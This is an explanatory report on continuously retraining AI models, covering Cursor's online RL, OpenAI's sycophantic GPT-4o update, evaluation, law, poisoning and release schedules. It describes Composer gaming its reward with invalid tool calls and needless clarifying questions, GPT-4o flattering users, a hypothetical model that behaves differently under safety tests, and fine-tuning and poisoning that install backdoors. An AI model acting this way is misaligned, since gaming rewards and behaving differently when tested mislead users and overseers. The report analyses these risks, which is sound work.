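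Recent systems have also become more like language models. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 400 million users, that generates an advert's identifier one token at a time. It learns from users' clicks and through RL in a single stream, and the training machines send new weights to the serving machines in real time. Showing random adverts to live users would cost money, so a separate reward model estimates what each candidate would earn. The complete system raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2%, but Kuaishou did not test it with frozen weights, so how much of the gain came from fresh weights is unknown. The model has 160 million parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes an advertising model at Douyin, ByteDance's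 Chinese video app, that also trains on streaming data and gets a new index of adverts about every minute.

These results give little reason to retrain a chatbot every minute. Liu and colleagues say that users' interests can shift from one minute to the next, while patterns in language "barely develop in a time scale of centuries". That exaggerates how stable language is, and some facts change much faster, such as how a programming library works or who runs a company. But a chatbot can use search to keep up with many of those changes without being retrained.

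### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the model on the suggestions people accept and reject.

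Sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is a distraction. One remedy is a separate filter. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small logistic regression with 11 inputs to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back, with a reward for each possible outcome. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

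0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model does better by showing it. If the chance is only 10%, the expected reward is −0.15 and the model does better by showing nothing. To use a different threshold t, the company would set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

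The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement was a reduction in unwanted suggestions. If people had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, for example, rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives neither the actual acceptance rate nor a margin of error.

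### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The short cycle follows from the training method, called a policy gradient. The method estimates how to change the weights with the formula

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(a | s)]

Here s is the situation (the state of someone's code), a is what the model did, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model would do it. This is how RL favours high-reward actions, but the average has to be taken over actions by the model being trained. As soon as Cursor changes the weights, the data it has already collected come from an earlier model.

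A developer can correct for this by weighting each old example by the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. The correction works badly when the two models differ a lot. If the old model made a certain suggestion once in 1,000 times and the new one makes it once in ten, each old example of that suggestion counts 100 times, and one programmer's hasty rejection can noticeably change the result. On-policy data, which the current model produced, avoid the problem. At Tab's scale, a two-hour cycle covers about 33 million requests.

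On-policy data loses much of its value when the model changes, so a company can't stockpile it. A competitor with as much current traffic could train its own model this way without matching Cursor's years of records. Old logs remain useful for other kinds of training, such as teaching a model to imitate programmers' own edits.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's model for longer tasks, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Developers usually train such a model on practice tasks in simulated software environments, but simulating the user is harder than simulating the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that the simulated computer also has to resemble a real user's very closely, because the model can sometimes detect a fake one.

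*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trained the model on real use instead. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. Engineers then test the new checkpoint for significant losses of ability, using the company's own CursorBench among other tests. If it passes, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, a setting in which the editor chooses the model for them. Each cycle takes about five hours.

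Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The post does not report how many people took part or how large the random variation was. The improvements are small, but the model had already been through conventional training, and Cursor could hope to improve it further with each cycle.

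It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the loop. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch about the later Composer 2.5, describes RL in a simulated version of Cursor's software and does not mention live feedback. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. Cursor could still apply live feedback after this training, but it mostly credits other methods in its account of the new model.

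Some of those methods are expensive. A loop that learns from users can refine a strong model, but that model still has to be trained first. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on a large amount of code before starting RL. In trials with a smaller model, the version that predicted code better after this stage also earned higher rewards in RL.

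Longer tasks will slow the loop down. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor updates the weights every five, the weights will change at least once before the user sees the result. Cursor would then have to wait longer between updates or train on data from older checkpoints. Each user would also give fewer reactions in a day. Jackson and colleagues expect those reactions to be clearer, since the user judges finished work, but a single verdict on hundreds of actions does little to show which ones were mistakes.

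### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer twice learned to earn rewards in ways that Cursor did not want. In the first case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file, so these examples earned neither a reward nor a penalty. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

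In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits and making no edit carried no penalty. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate. Tab also earns zero for doing nothing, but that incentive suits Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion, whereas someone who gives Composer a task usually wants the code to change.

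Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. But in both cases the reward failed to capture what users wanted. Engineers caught the second problem by tracking the share of responses with edits, which was not part of the reward. Real users make a training loop safer only if the company also measures something the model is not being trained to improve.

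### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people excessively. Users posted conversations in which it praised bad business ideas and even a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version within days.

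OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the problem. It believed that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Because the changes were made together, the episode does not show what the ratings would have done alone.

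Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether people liked the new model, and many people like flattery. Cursor's count of dissatisfied replies has the same weakness, because a model could lower the count either by writing better code or by describing bad code more confidently.

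Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal, because users who were too easily pleased will often discover the mistake when they run the program. But people can keep code for months without noticing a security flaw. Someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan or a symptom may never learn that the answer was wrong, so ratings are unsafe as the main training signal for such questions. Ratings are more useful for things users can judge themselves, such as whether an answer was too long, but the developer still needs a separate check on accuracy.

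The GPT-4o update was easier to reverse because it was an ordinary release and not part of a continuous loop. OpenAI had one earlier version to return to, and people noticed the change because it came all at once. If OpenAI had been releasing a checkpoint every five hours, it would have released about 14 more in the three days or so before it withdrew the update, some of them trained on conversations with the flattering model. A slower change could also go unnoticed. Suppose each checkpoint gives flattering answers 0.5% more often than the one before, a difference too small for a test to detect. After 100 updates, or three weeks, the rate would be about 65% higher. To catch this, the developer has to compare each new checkpoint with a fixed one from months earlier as well as with the previous one.

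### What makes a loop pay

A loop needs a lot of traffic because individual reactions are noisy. Suppose people accept 30% of a model's suggestions and an update raises this to 30.3%. By a standard rule of thumb, the company would need about 370,000 suggestions from each version to distinguish the improvement from chance. Even if only one in 20 of Tab's requests led to a suggestion, Cursor would collect enough for both versions in less than an hour. An editor that made 10,000 suggestions a day would need two and a half months.

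The feedback also has to be quick and easy to interpret, like a click or a press of the Tab key. ChatGPT has enough traffic, with hundreds of millions of users, but most never rate an answer, and their behaviour is ambiguous. Someone who stops replying may have found what they wanted or given up, and a follow-up question could mean interest or confusion. Requests also range from recipes to legal advice, so a reward that works for one kind may be harmful for another.

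Each update in Cursor's loop has to be cheap. It makes more sense to treat each cycle as one step in a long training run, and to compare the cost of the whole run with the total improvement, than to judge each update by the staleness it removes. With the staleness cost from the earlier examples, the square-root rule would recommend a five-hour interval only if an update cost about $235, and training on billions of tokens and running the tests almost certainly costs more. A company that wants on-policy data from real users has to release the model at each step. If every release needed weeks of safety testing, as a major new chatbot might, this way of training would be too slow to be worth much.

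A company also has to control both the weights and the product. Cursor can't run this kind of loop on the Claude and GPT models in its editor because it can't change their weights. When Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to a model through another company's product, they receive the requests but usually can't see whether the programmer kept the code. They are better placed to collect that information through their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

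Parts of a general-purpose chatbot can meet these conditions. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that ChatGPT's router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, was continuously trained on signals such as users switching models. It did not say this about the models themselves. A router makes a narrow choice, gets frequent feedback on it and takes little compute to update, so it is more like an advertising model than like the rest of ChatGPT.

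### Permission to use the data

The customers whose data would improve a model most may refuse to let a developer train on it. A bank's code and a law firm's drafts are valuable partly because others don't have them, and a model trained on them might reproduce a passage for a competitor. Since March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on data that customers send through its API unless they agree. Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar promise. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers, but not business customers, to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed. Cursor offers a privacy mode that keeps a user's code out of training, so its training loop uses data only from people who leave that mode off.

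Training mainly on consumers' data may improve the model for the wrong people. Hobbyists and students work on different problems than engineers at a large company do, and they may accept code that a professional reviewer would reject. The developer can pay contractors to imitate professional work or buy data from companies willing to sell it, but it then loses the low cost that made users' data attractive.

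European law also limits what contracts can allow. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a supplier may process personal data for a business customer only on the customer's instructions. If it trains its own model on the data, it is acting for its own purposes and needs its own legal basis. People can also ask a company to erase their data, which is hard to remove from a model's weights.

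American regulators have gone further in individual cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, to delete both their photos and the models it had built from them. In 2024 the FTC warned that quietly changing a privacy policy to permit AI training could be unfair or deceptive. An order to delete a model would be especially costly for a company that trains continuously, because every later checkpoint builds on the one trained on the disputed data. The company might have to go back to a checkpoint from before the violation and repeat all the training since then.

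A business could instead have a private loop that updates an adapter only for its staff. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code often differs from what the model usually sees. The difficulty is that a single company produces much less data. If 500 programmers each give the model 30 tasks a day, they produce 15,000 reactions a day, so their company would need about 50 days to detect the rise from 30% to 30.3% in the earlier example. A rise from 30% to 33% would take about half a day. Private loops could therefore be worthwhile where the general model makes large, consistent mistakes with a company's code, but most companies are too small to detect the 2% or 3% improvements that Cursor reported for Composer.

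## What each release costs besides computing

Even if training were free, each release would cost a developer money. Testers have to examine the new weights, and businesses that use the model have to check that their products still work. The developer may also have to report to a regulator or the public. Much of this work is the same for a small update as for a large one, which favours fewer, larger updates.

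### What happens before a release

A developer usually first runs automated tests of a model's abilities, such as sets of coding problems. Specialists then try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and other testers look for prompts that get around its refusals. Some developers also give early access to outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Much of the effort goes into getting the model to do its best, because a poor result may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires state-of-the-art methods for this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers might give the model more computing time or extra tools, or fine-tune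 it for the task.

Thorough testing takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 the company was giving some testers only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

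The results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. The same article reported that OpenAI sometimes tested a near-final checkpoint instead of the one it released. A former employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the two checkpoints were practically identical. That defence is reasonable if training stops soon after the test, but it would be hard to make for a model that had since trained on users' conversations for months.

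If a full round of testing took four weeks, a developer that updated its model every five hours would have about 134 versions in testing at once, and each would be four weeks old on release. At the staleness cost used in earlier examples, this delay would cost the developer about $9 million a month, however often it trained. For the $0.2 million update, that is more than four times the combined cost of training and staleness before counting the delay, which was $2 million a month.

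### Learning after the test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continuous learning would undermine the practice of evaluating each release. An evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next release. The essay contrasts such a model with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

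After six months, CodeBot might have learned how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discussed them for good reasons. It might also refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose. Or it might have learned to recognise safety tests by their formal style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. All of these changes could happen without an attacker. More frequent testing could make the last problem worse, because the model might learn from the tests.

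The essay does not test these scenarios, but there is good evidence that further training can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though not as much.

The initiative suggests four remedies and concedes that none is fully developed. The first is a limit on how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, with an automatic retest if it goes further. It is hard to choose what to measure, because Qi and colleagues' ten examples changed the model's behaviour a great deal with very little training. The second, a detailed log of what the model learned, would help investigators after an accident but would not prevent one.

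The essay also proposes keeping the parts of the network that encode safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and freezing the original weights is not enough, because an adapter can still change what the whole model does. Finally, regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring, which would require permanent access to the developer's systems. The initiative hopes that researchers can eventually check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived each update, but current methods for studying those mechanisms assume that the model does not change.

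CodeBot is an extreme case because nobody tests it between updates. A developer could instead collect a day's feedback, train a new checkpoint overnight and test it before release, as Cursor does on a shorter cycle. The deployed model would then again be the one that was tested, but the developer would only have time for tests that finish in a few hours.

### How European law treats an updated model

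Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and any later development by the same company "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". A developer that updates a model continuously would therefore not have to register each update as a new model, but it would have to keep the technical documentation current. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer also has to assess that risk throughout the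 model's life.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and later training counts toward the total. A model that began at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and used another 10²³ each week would pass that threshold after 20 weeks, and its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it makes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used computing "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) states that this threshold never applies to the original developer. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, but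 it also takes on the safety duties if the original model carried systemic risk.

Few companies will come close to the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 0.2% of its total chip-hours, so an outside company could repeat it every week for three and a half years before reaching a third of that total. Even then, the company would cross the threshold only if regulators counted the weekly updates as one modification. When a business fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers, the guidelines suggest that who made the change may depend on who controls the weights.

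Under the Code of Practice, developers of models with systemic risk run light, often automated, evaluations at set points, such as after a given amount of time or training. They carry out a full risk assessment before the model first goes on the market, and again if something, such as further post-training, materially undermines the earlier assessment. If the developer deliberately makes a change that does this, it must finish the new assessment and update its report to the EU's AI Office before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a duty that applies before a "significant update".

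A five-hour loop fits these rules awkwardly. The developer could argue that no single update is significant and that an automated check is enough each time. This argument would become less convincing as the updates added up, especially if the loop was meant to give the model new abilities. The developer might do better to assess the loop in advance, set firm limits on what it can change, and fully assess the model whenever it reaches one of those limits.

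The Code also requires slightly less reporting for a frozen model. Developers have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip the update for a model whose abilities and tendencies have not changed. A continuously trained model would rarely qualify.

The separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, create a similar incentive. They begin on 2 December 2027, and Mayer Brown explains that systems already in service by then will generally come under them only if their designs change significantly afterwards. The owner of an old recruitment tool therefore has a legal reason to avoid significant changes to its design.

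### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, as in Europe, later training counts towards the total. Before or when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025).

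The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A company with a continuous training loop would have a lot of control over how often it reports. It might never find a substantial change if it compared each checkpoint only with the one before, instead of with the last version it reported on.

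New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version copies California's reporting duty, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and uses the same phrase, "substantially modified version". Companies that only build applications on another company's model are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

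New York adds a state office that can make detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office could presumably clarify what counts as a substantial modification, leaving developers less discretion. New York will also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. If a model's weights changed several times on the day of an incident, the developer would need good records to work out which version was responsible.

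Neither state makes developers wait for official approval. The reports cost much less than the testing they describe, and developers already publish much of this information in the "system cards" for major releases. The law would seriously hinder continuous training only if regulators treated most small updates as substantial.

These rules mostly assume that the developer controls how its model changes. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, considers what would happen if each customer's copy learned separately. In his example, a developer takes care to prevent racial discrimination, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent causes the harm but is the least able to foresee it. If courts held the developer liable anyway, it would have a strong reason to restrict what customers'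 copies could learn.

### Customers who want the same model tomorrow

Many businesses want a model that doesn't change. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart told IBM's news site, explaining why people trust static weights. Developers therefore sell dated versions. For example, customers who requested "gpt-4-0613" got the GPT-4 weights of 13 June 2023 until OpenAI retired them. Developers announce retirements in advance, and Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice for public models.

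Customers use that time for regression testing, which means checking that a new version still does everything they relied on the old one to do. A typical company keeps a set of past tasks with known answers, runs both versions on them and investigates the differences. This is necessary even when the new version performs better on average, as these invented results for 1,000 tasks show.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
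|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 35 |

The new version gets 920 tasks right instead of 900, but it fails 45 that the old version got right. The company may have built a product around those tasks, and its customers are likely to notice the new failures before the improvements.

Even small changes in a model's style can break software. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions on coding problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working, even though a human reader would hardly have noticed the marks.

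Developers do not pay for their customers' testing, but the total cost can be large. If 10,000 businesses each spent $5,000 checking a new version, every release would cost them $50 million together. A developer that included this in the cost of an update would wait about three months between releases under the square-root rule, even if training were free.

A developer can avoid much of this cost by offering both fixed models and one that keeps changing. For GPT-4o, OpenAI sold dated versions alongside one called "chatgpt-4o-latest", which changed whenever ChatGPT's version did. A developer that trains a model continuously could likewise offer frozen copies to businesses that want them. It would have to keep chips available for each old copy, including those with few users, and would probably retire the copies after a while. Businesses using a retired copy would then have to test several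 months of changes at once.

Consumers can also object to change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days. Gradual updates might have upset fewer people, but those who were upset would have had no old version to request.

### Poisoned data and rollbacks

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to make it misbehave. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists it among the security risks that set AI apart from other software. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

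Modern attacks can be harder to notice. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The number hardly depended on the size of the model or its training data. Gibberish is a mild result, and the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters, so a more harmful attack on a leading model might need more documents. But if the number stays roughly constant, a very large dataset offers little protection.

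A continuous loop makes such attacks easier because anyone with an account can supply data. An attacker can also see within hours whether the attempt worked and try again. The developer can limit how much any one account influences an update, or hold the data back until someone has inspected it, though the delay makes the data less useful for reinforcement learning.

If an attack succeeds, the developer has to roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint. Storing the checkpoints is a minor expense. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so saving one every five hours would fill 3.5 petabytes in a year. Storing that much costs around $70,000 a month at typical cloud prices. The developer can find the bad update quickly by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half of the record that cannot contain the fault, and repeating. This narrows a year of updates to one in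 about 11 tests.

However, this search works only if the developer knows what to look for and the fault persists once it appears. Rolling back also discards everything the model learned after the bad update. If that update was three weeks old, the developer would lose about 100 updates and could not safely reuse the conversations from those weeks, because they include a compromised model's output. Customers would also have to adjust to a second sudden change in the model.

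### Can automated tests make small updates cheap?

Supporters of frequent updates can reply that a small change needs only a small test. Running a model on 10,000 test questions, with answers averaging 2,000 tokens, would cost about $400 at $20 per million tokens. Faults are also easier to trace in a small update than in one that combines several changes, like the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The EU's Code partly reflects this reasoning, since it permits automated checks between full assessments and lets developers reuse earlier work that still applies.

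The staff needed to interpret the tests would cost more than the computing. If each update had to pass 20 independent checks, each with a 1% false alarm rate, about 18% of harmless updates would fail at least one. With an update every five hours, that would be almost one false alarm a day, and the developer would have to investigate each one or make the checks less strict.

Automated tests also miss rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, by the statistical "rule of three". At that rate, a service that handles 100 million similar requests a day would give 30,000 dangerous answers. A planted trigger phrase is even harder to find, because the model behaves normally until somebody uses it.

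If the developer keeps reusing the same tests and releases only checkpoints that pass, it gradually selects for models that do well on those tests, whether or not they are safe elsewhere. The developer can keep some tests secret and replace others, but writing good new ones takes experts' time. Experts also have to find out whether a model can help with a complicated task such as developing a weapon, which may require trying several approaches over days or weeks.

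How much testing a release needs depends on the product. For a tool that only suggests the next line of code, automated tests and close monitoring may be enough, since programmers can reject a bad suggestion. A general-purpose model can do harm in many more ways, and even a small update could give it an ability that earlier versions lacked. Its developer could use automated tests for minor corrections and full evaluations for larger changes, but would need to repeat the full evaluation from time to time even if every small update had passed.

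## How frontier laboratories schedule training

Testing costs and customers' dislike of change favour large, infrequent updates, yet the leading laboratories release new models every few weeks. None of them publishes a training calendar, so outsiders have to infer one from release dates, knowledge cutoffs, release notes and, since November 2026, a few measurements of base models. Several safety incidents in 2026 revealed more, because companies that announced pauses in training also disclosed what they had been training.

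### Release dates

OpenAI's main releases from December 2025 to November 2026 came 28 to 77 days apart.

| Release | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

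The median gap is eight weeks, but it depends on which models are counted. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, counted 14 OpenAI models between January and 18 November, or one every 23 days. It counted the three versions of GPT-5.6, all released in July, separately. On the same basis, Anthropic released 12 models, Google 11 and Meta 7.

The next table lists recent releases from Anthropic and Google and an earlier series from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The dates for November and for Google's Argon come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements.

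| Developer | Releases | Gaps in days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 21, 48 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (13 October 2026), Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November), Neon (18 November) | 28, 2, 6 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (26 December 2024), R1 (20 January 2025), V3-0324 (24 March), R1-0528 (28 May), V3.1 (21 August), V3.2-Exp (29 September) | 25, 63, 65, 85, 39 |

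Google released Hydrogen two days after Carbon, too soon to have trained it in between, so the company must have worked on several models at once and chosen the release dates separately. Which date counts as a release is also somewhat arbitrary. Google announced Argon about two weeks before customers could use it, and gave Carbon to cybersecurity teams in late October, before its general release.

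Release dates also leave out models that are never released. Mowshowitz recounts that in late September OpenAI pulled a candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, then released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol a day later. The 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra therefore include at least one large model that OpenAI trained but did not release.

The gaps between DeepSeek's releases look much like OpenAI's, but according to DeepSeek, all six of its models descend from a single base model. R1 and the March and May revisions changed only the post-training. For V3.1, DeepSeek resumed pretraining on about 840 billion tokens, roughly 6% of the 14.8 trillion in the original run. From the release dates alone, nine months of updates to one base model could look like six separate training runs. DeepSeek has since moved on to a V4 series. The newest large Chinese model in TecAdmin's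 list is Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's training can't have ended before its knowledge cutoff, because it can't learn from text that nobody has written yet. The developers reported the cutoffs below.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | November 2023 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, updated | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months |
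| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30 September 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 30 September 2024 | 13 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | June 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 6 months |
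| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 5½ months |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same knowledge cutoff, although OpenAI released them three months apart. If OpenAI had pretrained a new base model for GPT-5.1, it would probably have added more recent text, which customers value and which is cheap to collect. OpenAI more likely reused the old base model and changed the post-training. But the shared cutoff doesn't prove this, because a laboratory might train a new network on an old dataset to save the work of preparing another one or to compare two designs fairly.

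A later cutoff is harder to interpret because the developer may have retrained from scratch, continued pretraining an existing base, or added newer material in post-training. In January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff forward by seven months without renaming the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute the change to an extended training dataset but don't specify how the company trained on it. OpenAI also said that fresher data helped the model write better search queries, which is a reason to keep updating even a model that can search.

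GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. OpenAI therefore probably did not pretrain it on a fresh crawl of the web after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Either the two share a base that received some extra data, or OpenAI prepared both bases at around the same time. GPT-6.2 Sol came out on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra but has a later cutoff, so models with the same version number may not have learned from exactly the same data.

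Every model in the table reached customers at least about three months after its cutoff, but OpenAI's main releases typically came eight weeks apart. Unless consecutive releases share a base model, OpenAI must start work on one model before finishing the previous one.

However, cutoff dates are less precise than they look. Some developers give the date of their latest training data, while others give the date up to which they consider the model's knowledge reliable. Training data usually covers the last few months before a cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years afterward.

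### Which releases share a base model

Developers sometimes confirm that two products share a model. According to OpenAI's release notes, o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3, the company's reasoning model from April 2025, but runs longer before answering. TecAdmin reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. These statements are about variants within one generation, so they don't show whether the next generation starts from the same base.

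On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published better evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports measurements of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the measurements show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but argued that laboratories need shared measures to agree on safety limits. In December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the equivalent curve for Claude.

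Both used pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. The laboratory measures it on the base model, before post-training, so two releases built on exactly the same base should have the same loss however differently they behave. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported some of the values that Kaplan compared with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

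| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
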